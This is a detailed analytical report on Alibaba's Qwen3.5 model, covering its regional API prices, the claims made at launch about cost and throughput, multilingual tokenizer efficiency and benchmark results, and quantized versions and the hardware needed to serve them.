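| Qwen3.5-Plus, mainland China | Up to 128,000 | $0.115 | $0.688 |
| | 128,000 to 256,000 | $0.287 | $1.72 |
| | 256,000 to 1 million | $0.573 | $3.44 |
| Open model, international | Up to 256,000 | $0.60 | $3.60 |
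| Open model, mainland China | Up to 128,000 | $0.172 | $1.032 |
| | 128,000 to 256,000 | $0.43 | $2.58 |

The Plus version was cheaper, even though it had the longer context window and built-in tools. Alibaba gives no reason. It may have wanted to steer customers towards the product that only it sells, or Plus may cost it less to run because more people share the same servers.

The length of the input sets the rate for the whole request. Outside mainland China, the input for a single request cost $0.10 at 250,000 tokens and $0.36 at 300,000. Anyone whose input is just over the limit for the lower rate could save a lot by trimming it.

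Within weeks, discounts had appeared. Price Per Token's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B API Pricing 2026* (2026) listed the open model from $0.39 for input and $2.34 for output on 5 March. LLM Reference lists the same prices for the marketplace OpenRouter and for another Alibaba Cloud service, and $0.60 and $3.60 for the US host Together AI. The lower prices are exactly 65% of Alibaba's list price for both input and output, so they look like a discount from Alibaba rather than a rival host's own pricing. Artificial Analysis found no host other than Alibaba on 17 February, so the earliest requests through OpenRouter probably went to Alibaba too.

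By December 2026, Alibaba had cut some prices sharply and left others unchanged. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.5-plus* product page lists 0.8 yuan for input and 4.8 yuan for output in Beijing, the same as at launch. Virginia and Frankfurt now have the Beijing prices, a cut of about 71% for short inputs in Virginia. Singapore prices are still equivalent to $0.40 and $2.40 for inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, but the prices for longer inputs have fallen from $1.20 and $7.20 to about $0.50 and $3.00. Singapore is now the cheapest of the four regions for very long inputs.

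### "60% cheaper" than what?

Reuters reported Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.5 was "60% cheaper to use" than its "immediate predecessor". eWeek's *Alibaba Launches Qwen3.5 AI Model With 60% Lower Costs, 8x Throughput* (2026) and VentureBeat repeated the figure, but none of the three named the earlier model. The figure isn't in the launch post or the corporate announcement, where Alibaba mentions only "a significant reduction in deployment expenses". Reuters also quotes a statement that isn't in the announcement, so Alibaba probably sent reporters a separate text.

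There are two obvious candidates among the models Alibaba was selling at the time. This is how much less Qwen3.5-Plus cost at its international price for inputs of up to 256,000 tokens:

| Older model | Its price (input / output) | Saving on input | Saving on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, up to 32,000 input tokens | $1.20 / $6 | 67% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Max, 32,000 to 128,000 | $2.40 / $12 | 83% | 80% |
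| Qwen3-Max, 128,000 to 252,000 | $3 / $15 | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen-Plus, thinking on | $0.40 / $4 | None | 40% |
| Qwen-Plus, thinking off | $0.40 / $1.20 | None | Costs twice as much |

Qwen3-Max is the better fit because its lowest output price was $6, and $2.40 is exactly 60% less. Alibaba's announcement also uses it for comparison. But the 60% may not refer to prices. Qwen3.5 has at least 60% fewer parameters than Qwen3-Max, so its weights need at least 60% less memory at the same precision, which would explain the phrase "deployment expenses".

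By name, though, the immediate predecessor of Qwen3.5-Plus was Qwen-Plus, whose customers gained much less. Alibaba had charged them more than three times as much for output with thinking on as with thinking off. Qwen3.5-Plus has a single output rate between those two. A company that used Qwen-Plus without thinking, for example to sort customer emails, would have paid the same for input after switching but twice as much for output.

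In mainland China, the saving also depends on which month's Qwen3-Max price is used for comparison. In the January edition of Alibaba Cloud's *Model list*, Qwen3-Max output cost $1.836 per million tokens there for short inputs. By the launch in February, it cost $1.434. Qwen3.5-Plus output therefore cost 63% less than Qwen3-Max output had in January, but only 52% less than it did in February.

### One eighteenth of Gemini 3 Pro's price

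News coverage emphasized that Qwen3.5 was cheaper than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Caixin Global put the comparison in its headline, *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.5-Plus, Undercutting Gemini 3 Pro on Cost* (2026), and VentureBeat told corporate buyers that Qwen3.5 cost about one eighteenth as much.

Google charged $2 for input and $12 for output on Gemini requests of up to 200,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-Plus cost $0.115 and $0.688 in mainland China, so Gemini was about 17.4 times as expensive for both input and output. At an exchange rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the ratio would be exactly 18. Outside mainland China, Qwen3.5-Plus cost $0.40 and $2.40, one fifth of Gemini's price, and the open model cost three tenths of Gemini's price.

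So the figure was correct for a developer in Beijing with short inputs, but not for most of the American companies VentureBeat was addressing. They could get close to that figure by December, after Alibaba extended its Beijing prices to Virginia, but by then Gemini 3 Pro was no longer Google's current model.

### What the throughput figures measure

Alibaba also told reporters that Qwen3.5 was eight times better at processing large workloads. This has nothing to do with the quality of its answers. eWeek and VentureBeat both took it to mean throughput, and the closest number in the launch post by Alibaba Cloud is 8.6, again in comparison with Qwen3-Max:

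| Tokens in context | Compared with Qwen3-Max | Compared with Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8.6 times | 3.5 times |
| 256,000 | 19.0 times | 7.2 times |

These are ratios of decoding throughput, the number of output tokens a system generates per second across all its users. They rise with context length because most of Qwen3.5's layers keep a fixed-size memory, so its cache of earlier tokens grows slowly. Qwen3-235B has full attention in all 94 layers, each with four key-value heads of 128 entries, so it stores 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 192,512 bytes per token, about six times as much as Qwen3.5's 30,720.

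Suppose a server is writing answers in eight conversations at once. At every step it has to read the weights those eight tokens need and all eight caches. The table gives the weights first and the caches second, using the same assumptions about expert use as the earlier calculation for batches:

| Length of each conversation | Qwen3-235B reads | Qwen3.5 reads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 tokens | 198 + 50 = 248 GB | 130 + 9 = 139 GB | 1.8 |
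| 262,144 tokens | 198 + 404 = 602 GB | 130 + 65 = 195 GB | 3.1 |

In short conversations, both models spend most of their time reading weights, and the cache hardly matters. In long ones, the cache makes up two thirds of the reading for Qwen3-235B but only one third for Qwen3.5. From short to long conversations, the ratio between the two models rises by a factor of 1.7, close to the 2.1 in Alibaba's figures.

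Alibaba's ratios are higher at both lengths. Smaller caches let a server with spare memory handle more conversations at once, so it produces more tokens each time it reads the weights. Drafting several tokens at a time may also have helped, since Qwen3-235B was not built for it. The launch post doesn't give the hardware, the number of users or the number format, so nobody outside Alibaba can repeat the test exactly. SemiAnalysis's page on the model gives Alibaba's ratios but no serving measurements of its own.

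The chart in The Decoder's article is somewhat reassuring. Qwen3-235B has 2.5 times the throughput of Qwen3-Max at 32,000 tokens and 2.6 times at 256,000, so those two models slow down at nearly the same rate as the input grows. Only Qwen3.5's speed advantage grows substantially, as expected from the difference in attention layers.

### Why throughput is neither speed nor price

The Decoder and VentureBeat both reported the throughput ratios as speed, writing that Qwen3.5 "processes requests 19 times faster" or "decodes 19 times faster" than Qwen3-Max. But higher throughput can also mean serving more users at the same speed. If an old system writes 2,000 tokens per second for 40 users, each user gets 50 tokens per second. A system with 8.6 times the throughput could serve 344 users at that rate. The operator would need far fewer servers, but each user would get text at the same speed as before.

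The comparison page from Artificial Analysis lists the speed a single user sees as 86 tokens per second for Qwen3.5 and 54 for Claude Opus 5, a newer model from July 2026, at low effort. Qwen3.5 still took longer to answer because it wrote out its reasoning first. Its answer began after 39 seconds, and a short reply was complete after 45 seconds, compared with 12 for Claude.

Prices also don't follow throughput very closely. If running a server costs the same per hour, 8.6 times the throughput cuts the cost of each output token by 88%, but Alibaba's output price fell by 60% between Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.5-Plus at that length. At about 256,000 tokens, the same calculation gives a 95% cut in cost, but the price fell by 84%. Alibaba may have kept part of the saving, and it also has costs that decoding throughput doesn't measure, such as processing the input.

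The new design may partly explain why prices rise less steeply with input length for Qwen3.5-Plus than for the older Qwen-Plus. In mainland China, output from Qwen-Plus with thinking on cost eight times as much in the longest input band as in the shortest. For Qwen3.5-Plus, it costs five times as much.

### What the price of a token leaves out

A low price per token saves little if a model uses many tokens. Qwen3.5 used 86 million output tokens on February's Intelligence Index, which cost about $310 at $3.60 per million. Customers pay the same rate for reasoning as for answers, and only about 6 million of those tokens were for answers, so the output cost about $52 per million answer tokens.

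The older Qwen3-235B used 27% fewer tokens on the same tests. If Qwen3.5's tokens were 40% cheaper, its output for the whole index would cost only 18% less than the older model's. But Qwen3.5 scored far higher, so the extra tokens had some benefit.

Artificial Analysis's later figures for cost per task include input as well as output. These come from version 4.3.2, the harder index of autumn 2026:

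| Model and setting | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens, whole index | Cost of whole index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, thinking on | 18 | $0.47 | 95 million | $941 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 39 | $1.10 | 26 million | $1,561 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium effort | 45 | $2.19 | 49 million | $2,732 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 51 | $5.86 | 140 million | $7,275 |

Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, seven to eight times as much as the open-weight Qwen3.5. At low effort, Claude wrote barely a quarter as many tokens, so it cost only 2.3 times as much per task, and it scored more than twice as high.

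Whether Qwen3.5 is the better buy depends on how much a failure costs. If the index were a success rate, which it is not, Qwen3.5 would fail 82% of tasks and Claude 61%. Claude costs $0.63 more per task but would fail 21 fewer times in a hundred, so it would be cheaper overall once a failed attempt costs more than $0.63 / 0.21 = $3, or about three minutes of work at $60 an hour. By the autumn, Qwen3.5 was poor value for hard tasks that a person has to check, but it could still save money on easy tasks that both models get right, or on tasks where software can discard the failures automatically.

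### One agent job at several prices

Agents make the arithmetic less intuitive because they send the same material again and again. Suppose an agent needs 40 requests to fix a bug. The first contains 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each later request is 2,000 tokens longer, because it also includes the previous step and its result. The model writes 1,000 tokens each time, so the total output is 40,000 tokens. The total input is:

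40 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 1,960,000 tokens

About 98% of the tokens are input, although the longest single request has only 88,000 tokens. The table uses GPT-5.2 as a US rival, at the prices of $1.75 and $14 listed by JadeGate, a site that compares model prices.

| Model, at prices of February 2026 | Cost of the job |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, mainland China | $0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, international | $0.88 |
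| Qwen-Plus, thinking on, international | $0.94 |
| Open Qwen3.5 on Alibaba Cloud, international | $1.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.99 |
| Qwen3-Max, international | $4.81 |

Qwen3.5-Plus is 82% cheaper than Qwen3-Max here, because most of the requests are long enough to fall into Qwen3-Max's more expensive second price band. It is only 7% cheaper than Qwen-Plus, because the input price didn't change and input makes up most of the bill. The advertised 60% saving could therefore be far too low or far too high for an agent developer, depending on which model they were replacing.

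The comparison with GPT-5.2 assumes that both models need the same number of steps. If Qwen3.5-Plus took 80 steps instead of 40, its input would grow to 7.12 million tokens and the job would cost $3.04. That is about 3.5 times the cost of 40 steps, because later requests are longer. Qwen3.5-Plus would still be cheaper than GPT-5.2, but the saving would fall from more than three quarters to a quarter.

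Caching cuts the cost of this repeated input. The provider stores its work on text it has already read and charges less when the same text is sent again. On Alibaba Cloud's December price list, storing a token costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of that normal price. If the agent stores each token once and reads it back in every later request, the Singapore price of the 40-step job falls from $0.88 to about $0.21. OpenAI offered a similar discount on GPT-5.2, which lowers the price of the job on that model from $3.99 to about $1.04, so the ratio between the two models' prices hardly changes.

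Alibaba offers caching under the general name qwen3.5-plus but not for the version dated 15 February, although the page describes the two as functionally equivalent. A developer who pins the dated version to keep the model from changing therefore pays full price for repeated input.

### When self-hosting pays

A company that downloads the weights pays nothing per token, but it pays for the server whether or not anyone is using it. VentureBeat puts the memory needed at 256 gigabytes for a compressed version and 512 for comfort, and serving many people takes a machine with several GPUs. The number of jobs that justifies the expense is:

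jobs per hour to break even = cost of the server per hour / price of one job from a host

Suppose an eight-GPU server costs $25 an hour, including the electricity and the share of an engineer's time. That is only an illustration, as rental prices vary a lot. For the 40-step job, the result depends heavily on which hosted price the company could otherwise get:

| Alternative to self-hosting | Price per job | Jobs per hour to break even | Output tokens per second |
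|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, Singapore, without caching | $0.88 | 28 | 320 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, Singapore, with caching | $0.21 | 116 | 1,290 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, Virginia, with caching, December 2026 | $0.06 | 405 | 4,500 |

A rate of 1,290 tokens per second means 15 agents writing at the same time, day and night, at 86 tokens per second each. If employees use the system for only eight hours a day and the server runs for 24, it has to handle three times as much during those hours. A software company with hundreds of busy developers might manage that, but a law firm that summarises a few contracts a day would be wasting its money. Alibaba's price cuts have raised the threshold, and at the Virginia price even a busy company would struggle to beat the hosted service on cost alone.

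There are other reasons to self-host. Alibaba's page lists fine-tuning as unsupported for the dated versions of Qwen3.5-Plus, so a company that wants to train the model on its own tasks, as Mercor did, needs the open weights. Some organisations must control where their data goes. At launch, customers could choose to have their Qwen3.5-Plus data stored in Virginia, but Alibaba could still run the model in other countries. The service that ran models only in the United States offered the older Qwen-Plus but not Qwen3.5.

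Many of these companies would find it easier to use an outside host. By the autumn, Artificial Analysis listed eight providers of the open model, including Alibaba, DeepInfra and Parasail. These providers spread the cost of their servers over many customers, which a single company with uneven demand can't do. A company can also start with a host and later run the same weights on its own machines if its usage grows enough to fill a server.

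## What does support for 201 languages mean?

Alibaba claims that Qwen3.5 supports 201 languages and dialects, but has not said how well the model must handle a language for it to count as supported. The model works well in widely used languages. In an independent test with rarer ones, such as Hausa and Quechua, it did far better than its predecessor but still failed most of the time.

### The count and the missing list

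In its launch post, Alibaba Cloud says support grew from 119 to 201 languages. The earlier figure matches the one Alibaba announced for Qwen3 in 2025. The business news site Verdict and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Alibaba's Latest Open-Weight Qwen3.5 Enters a Crowded Field* both report that the previous version supported 82. That figure is almost certainly the number of languages added (201 − 119 = 82), mistaken for the previous total.

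None of Alibaba's main launch documents lists the 201 languages. Its corporate announcement names Hawaiian, Fijian and "Niger-Congo languages" among the additions. Niger-Congo is a family of well over a thousand languages, some with tens of millions of speakers, such as Swahili and Yoruba, and others with a few hundred, so the phrase gives little idea of which ones were added. Alibaba's *Our Approach*, a page about the Qwen family, mentions Swahili, Khmer, Lao, Nepali, Telugu, Bengali and Urdu, along with "many regional dialects". Because dialects are included, the total depends on how Alibaba separates them, for example on whether it counts Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic as one or two.

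Maxime Labonne, the machine-learning researcher who wrote the Hugging Face community article on the launch, knew of no open model that covered more languages. But Labonne warned that Qwen tends to be "very generous" in what it calls support, and that quality is not guaranteed for low-resource languages, which have little text to train on.

### Why some languages need more tokens

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Most developers build that vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a large sample of text, adds the combination to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. In English, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", and "th" and "e" into "the".

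A language with little text in the sample gets few merges, so its words stay in small pieces. The writing system can make this worse. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (Kim and Jung, 2026) explains that the usual way of storing text takes one byte for a plain Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic one, and three for a character in Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Thai or Chinese. The Hindi greeting नमस्ते (namaste) has six such characters, so it takes 18 tokens if the vocabulary has no merges for it, six if it has an entry for each character, and one if it has the whole word. In Latin letters, "namaste" takes at most seven tokens.

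*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani et al., 2026) measured the effect on Qwen3 by running its tokenizer on the same texts in many languages. The last column is calculated from the paper's ratios.

| Language | Tokens needed for each English token | English tokens' worth of text in a 262,144-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 1.43 | 183,000 |
| Māori | 2.33 | 113,000 |
| Amharic | 4.12 | 64,000 |
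| Hindi | 4.46 | 59,000 |
| Gujarati | 6.80 | 39,000 |
| Burmese | 9.02 | 29,000 |
| Odia | 9.79 | 27,000 |

An Odia speaker therefore paid almost ten times as much as an English speaker for the same content and filled the context window almost ten times as fast. Qwen3 officially supported Odia and Burmese but not Māori or Amharic, so official support did not indicate that its tokenizer handled a language efficiently.

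### What 100,000 more entries change

Qwen3.5's vocabulary has about 250,000 entries, up from 150,000. According to Alibaba Cloud, this makes encoding and decoding 10–60% more efficient "across most languages".

The extra entries add little to the model's size. Each one needs a row of 4,096 numbers in the input table and another in the output table, so 100,000 of them add about 0.8 billion parameters, or 0.2% of the total.

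How much extra vocabulary entries help depends on which languages get them. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) compares the tokenizer of the older Qwen2.5, whose vocabulary also had about 150,000 entries, with two that have 32,000. The larger vocabulary cut token counts by 38–58% in Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but by only 3–11% in the other ten languages. In the four Indian languages tested, a Qwen2.5 token covered between 0.7 and 1.1 characters on average, compared with 4.7 in English, and a single letter could take more than one token.

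Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, doubled the vocabulary of their tokenizer from 131,072 to 262,144 entries. The token count for the median language fell from 1.01 to 0.92 times that of GPT-4o's tokenizer, a saving of about 9%. Choosing the entries differently had a much larger effect on some languages. Another version, with exactly as many entries as GPT-4o's tokenizer, needed 72% fewer tokens for Odia but 21% more for German. The saving for Odia was largely because the researchers had used more text in Indian languages and kept vowel signs attached to their letters.

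That makes the lower end of Alibaba's range easy to believe. The upper end probably required both a larger vocabulary and a different mix of languages used to build it. Mehta and colleagues also looked at Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model in the family. They found that it improved on Qwen3 in several languages, but languages in non-Latin scripts were still at a disadvantage.

### The saving on one document

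Alibaba's "10–60%" gain in efficiency is ambiguous. The 60% could mean 60% more text per token, which is 37.5% fewer tokens for the same text, or it could mean 60% fewer tokens.

Based on *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), a Ukrainian court decision of 1,000 words takes about 3,902 tokens with Qwen3's tokenizer. The table applies Alibaba's range to this token count and uses the international launch prices of Qwen3.5-Plus. "Writing" in the table means producing a Ukrainian text of the same length.

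| Tokenizer | Tokens | Cost of reading | Cost of writing | Decisions that fit in 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3's | 3,902 | 0.16 cents | 0.94 cents | 67 |
| 10% more text per token | 3,547 | 0.14 cents | 0.85 cents | 73 |
| 60% more text per token | 2,439 | 0.10 cents | 0.59 cents | 107 |
| 60% fewer tokens | 1,561 | 0.06 cents | 0.37 cents | 167 |

Ukrainian's place in this range is unknown. Llama 4's tokenizer needs 2,434 tokens for the same decision, so under the more modest reading, even the largest gain would only bring Qwen to about the same count. The difference in cost is trivial for a single document, but a court archive with a million decisions would cost between $620 and $1,420 to read instead of $1,560.

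Thinking mode reduces the benefit of the new vocabulary. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that the models it examined almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. If Qwen3.5 does the same, the new vocabulary makes the question and answer cheaper but hardly changes the cost of the reasoning, which often makes up most of the bill.

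### Eight tests, far fewer languages

Alibaba Cloud published eight multilingual scores at launch:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU (general knowledge) | 89.5 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 88.5 |
| MMLU-ProX (harder knowledge questions) | 83.7 | 85.7 | 87.7 | 84.7 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | 87.5 | 86.2 | 90.5 | 85.6 |
| NOVA-63 (questions in many languages) | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 59.1 |
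| Global PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 90.9 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 89.8 |
| PolyMATH (mathematics) | 62.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 73.3 |
| WMT24++ (translation) | 78.8 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 78.9 |
| MAXIFE (following instructions) | 88.4 | 79.2 | 87.5 | 88.2 |

Qwen3.5 came first on NOVA-63 and last of the four models on MMMLU, INCLUDE and Global PIQA. Gemini led on six of the eight tests. The gaps were mostly small except on PolyMATH, so in February 2026 Qwen3.5 was a reasonable alternative to the US models for the languages these tests cover.

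Alibaba's multilingual benchmarks cover far fewer than 201 languages. Alibaba averaged MMLU-ProX over 29 languages and WMT24++ over 55, and ran MAXIFE in 23 settings, one of them English. WMT24++, the broadest of the three, leaves out at least 146 of the languages and dialects Alibaba counts as supported.

The averages also don't show how well the model does in its weakest languages. If Qwen3.5 scored 88 in 26 of the MMLU-ProX languages and 56 in the other three, its average would still be 84.7. Alibaba's launch post did not include scores for individual languages, so a speaker of Khmer or Yoruba can't tell from the table how well the model handles their language.

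Separate scores for each language would not always be conclusive, because some tests are small. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) notes that Global PIQA has only 100 questions per language. As the researchers trained their own small models, Igbo scores jumped by up to 16 points from one saved version to the next.

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that many such tests mainly measure knowledge or mathematics. They found that over 96% of the older Qwen3-235B's mistakes on INCLUDE in Bengali and Chinese came from missing facts, not from misunderstanding the question. Across six versions of open models, INCLUDE scores also did not predict which ones users preferred in other languages. Six is a small sample, but the objection makes sense, because a model can pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question in a language that it writes badly.

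### What survives a chain of translations

The same researchers built a test in which models have to write. It has 200 English texts, including scientific abstracts, dialogue and slang. The model translates each text through a chain of four languages and back into English. Another AI model compares the result with the original and deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text needs a score of at least 80 to pass, so one critical error fails it.

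Three chains use well-resourced languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian. Three more include medium-resource languages such as Icelandic, Tagalog and Punjabi. The African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. These are the percentages of texts that passed, with thinking on for all models except Gemini and Gemma:

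| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 89.5 | 82.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5 | 89.8 | 80.0 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.0 | 61.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 74.8 | 54.8 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Qwen3.5 did much better than Qwen3-235B, which got almost no texts through the African chain. Qwen3-235B did not officially support Amharic or Quechua, so some of the gain may come from languages Alibaba has since added. On the two low-resource chains together, Qwen3.5 averaged 28.0%, less than half of Gemini 3 Flash's 59.2%. With thinking turned off, Qwen3.5's average fell to 18.2%.

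The chains make the model look worse than it would on a single translation, because errors accumulate over five steps. If every step were equally reliable, a pass rate of 41% would mean that about 84% of texts passed each step. The figure would be 68% for the South American chain and 98% for the high-resource chains. But Spanish and Portuguese probably cause few of the failures, which would put the rate for steps involving Quechua and Guarani below 68%. The test can't separate the results for Quechua from those for Guarani, and it relies mainly on one AI judge.

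Alibaba advertises support for 201 languages across the whole Qwen3.5 family. The 35B model's result, in the last row of the table, fits that claim least well. It passed only 2.8% of the texts on the low-resource chains, a tenth of the large model's rate. Size isn't the only factor, since Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, beat the large Qwen3.5 on the African chain. Anyone choosing a small Qwen3.5 model for a rare language should first have a fluent speaker check its output.

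### How Singapore built on Qwen

Open weights allow others to improve a model's performance in languages it handles poorly. AI Singapore, which runs the country's national AI programme, develops the Sea-Lion family of models for Southeast Asia. In November 2025, three months before Qwen3.5's release, TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported that the latest version used Qwen3-32B instead of a Meta model. The developers trained it on another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, equal to less than 0.3% of the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3.

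Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* ranks the resulting model first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on a Southeast Asian benchmark, and says it can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists Llama and Gemma alongside Qwen among the four model families that Sea-Lion variants are built on, so the switch to Qwen was not exclusive.

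AI Singapore later used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as a teacher for a smaller model. Its model card from May 2026, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, describes a version of Sea-Lion that is based on Qwen3.6-27B and trained to match the large model's probabilities for each next token. The training texts were in English and seven regional languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Filipino, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. This training can improve what the small model writes in Burmese or Tamil, but it does not reduce the number of tokens a text takes up, because Sea-Lion keeps Qwen3.6's tokenizer.

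## Who took up the model, and on which chips does it run?

Qwen3.5 runs on data-centre chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Huawei and Moore Threads. Testers have published speeds for the NVIDIA and AMD chips, but the support documents for the Chinese chips contain none. Hugging Face counted about 837,000 downloads of the model in the month before 24 November 2026. One of the smaller Qwen3.5 models, which fits on a laptop, has had about ten times as many downloads in a month.

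### How much hardware does it need?

A server needs enough memory for the model's 807 gigabytes of weights and the conversations it is handling. Qwen's sample commands spread both over eight GPUs. Eight NVIDIA H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes in total, which is enough, and the copy of the model card on Dell's section of Hugging Face lists a Dell server with H200s as compatible. Eight of the older H100s have only 640 gigabytes, so running the model on them requires a second server or a compressed copy.

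Quantization produces such a copy by storing each weight with fewer bits. The original uses 16 bits per weight, and Qwen also publishes an 8-bit version of about half the size. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so 4-bit formats divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own scale. In MXFP4, the format AMD chose, a group has 32 weights, and each stored number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. If three weights are 0.9, −2.3 and 5.2 times the group's scale, the file stores 1, −2 and 6. These errors are large for single weights, but they partly cancel because each layer adds up thousands of products.

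AMD's version takes up 239 gigabytes, according to the deployment page of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. That is about the size to expect if AMD compressed only the experts. The scales add a quarter of a bit per weight, so the 387 billion expert parameters would take 206 gigabytes at 4.25 bits each, and the other 16 billion would take 32 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

Smaller copies of the model exist for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. The Hugging Face user ubergarm made two of the copies in the table, and Willison gives the size of Unsloth's smallest copy.

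| Version | Average bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 807 GB |
| Qwen's 8-bit version | 8 | About 400 GB |
| AMD's MXFP4 | 4.7 | 239 GB |
| ubergarm's IQ4_KSS | 4.2 | 208 GB |
| ubergarm's IQ2_KL | 3.0 | 148 GB |
| Unsloth's "1-bit" version | 1.9 | 94 GB |

VentureBeat's minimum of 256 gigabytes is therefore enough for a 4-bit copy and one or two very long conversations. Its more comfortable figure of 512 gigabytes would hold the 8-bit version.

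### What compression costs in quality

Going from 8 bits to 4 seems to cost very little. NVIDIA tested its 4-bit version from February against Qwen's 8-bit one:

| Version | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 | SciCode | AIME 2025 | AA-LCR | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 88.3 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 46.7 | 91.8 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| 4-bit | 88.0 | 87.1 | 84.3 | 47.9 | 92.2 | 70.1 | 75.6 |

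The 4-bit version did better than the 8-bit version on four tests and worse on two. Rounding the weights is unlikely to have improved the model, so these differences are probably due to chance. NVIDIA released a second 4-bit version on 29 June and tested the 8-bit version again. The same 8-bit weights scored 68.8 on AA-LCR this time, 0.8 points lower than before.

NVIDIA did not test the 16-bit original, but on the five tests that Alibaba also used, the original's published scores are within 1.3 points of NVIDIA's 8-bit results.

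Perplexity can reveal smaller losses. vLLM's page lists a perplexity of 3.43 for AMD's version, which rounds both the weights and the intermediate results, and 3.39 for another 4-bit version, which rounds the weights but keeps the intermediate results at 16 bits. AMD's version has a perplexity about 1% worse, but it generated 119 tokens per second on a slightly faster chip, compared with 75 for the other version.

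None of this applies to the smallest files. A weight stored in two bits has only four possible values, so anyone considering the 94-gigabyte version should first compare it with a hosted copy on their own tasks.

### Why the serving programs needed new code

Qwen's model card lists four programs that can run the model. vLLM and SGLang are for busy servers, KTransformers splits the work between GPUs and CPUs, and Hugging Face's Transformers is for quick tests and moderate use. At launch, Qwen told users of vLLM, SGLang and Transformers to install development versions because the stable releases did not yet support the new design.

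A GPU needs a separate small program, called a kernel, for each kind of calculation. Gated DeltaNet needs one method for reading a prompt in blocks and another for writing one token at a time. A design note for Huawei's MindStudio tools, still a draft in June, lists both methods, along with several smaller operations that Qwen3 did not use. Getting started was easier for AMD because the DeltaNet kernels in vLLM were written in Triton, a language that works on chips from several makers (AMD, 2026).

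The fixed-size memory also makes it harder to reuse earlier computation. If two requests begin with the same 50,000 tokens, the software can reuse the KV cache up to the point where they differ, because every token has its own entries. A DeltaNet matrix blends the tokens, so the software can resume only from a point where it saved a copy of the matrix. vLLM still labels this kind of reuse experimental for Qwen3.5. That is a drawback for agents, which send nearly the same history at every step.

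On Hugging Face, the developer of a memory calculator for planning hardware purchases posted an estimate of 30 kilobytes of cache per token at 8-bit precision. A user pointed out that the correct figure was 15. The calculator had not accounted for the model's new layout and assumed full attention in all 60 layers, which quadrupled the result. It had also assumed that each attention head was half its real size, which partly offset the first error. The developer fixed both errors.

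### Speed on NVIDIA and AMD chips

NVIDIA (2026) dates its hosted version of the model to 16 February, the day of the launch. It lists supported chips from the A100 to the GB200, but the H100 example shows that a normal server with supported chips may still have too little memory for the model.

NVIDIA tested the model's speed on two B200 GPUs with 942 requests from coding-agent sessions, and vLLM's page gives the results. The requests averaged about 64,000 input tokens, most of them repeated from earlier turns. With 16 requests running at once, each GPU generated 936 tokens per second, which works out to about 117 per request across both GPUs. Reusing earlier input helped keep the average wait for the first token to 0.7 seconds.

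The same test gives an acceptance rate for multi-token prediction, a figure missing from the model card. The module drafted three tokens at a time, and each pass of the full model yielded 3.2 to 3.3 tokens, which works out to about an 86% chance of acceptance for each drafted token. Code is fairly predictable, so the rate may be lower for other text.

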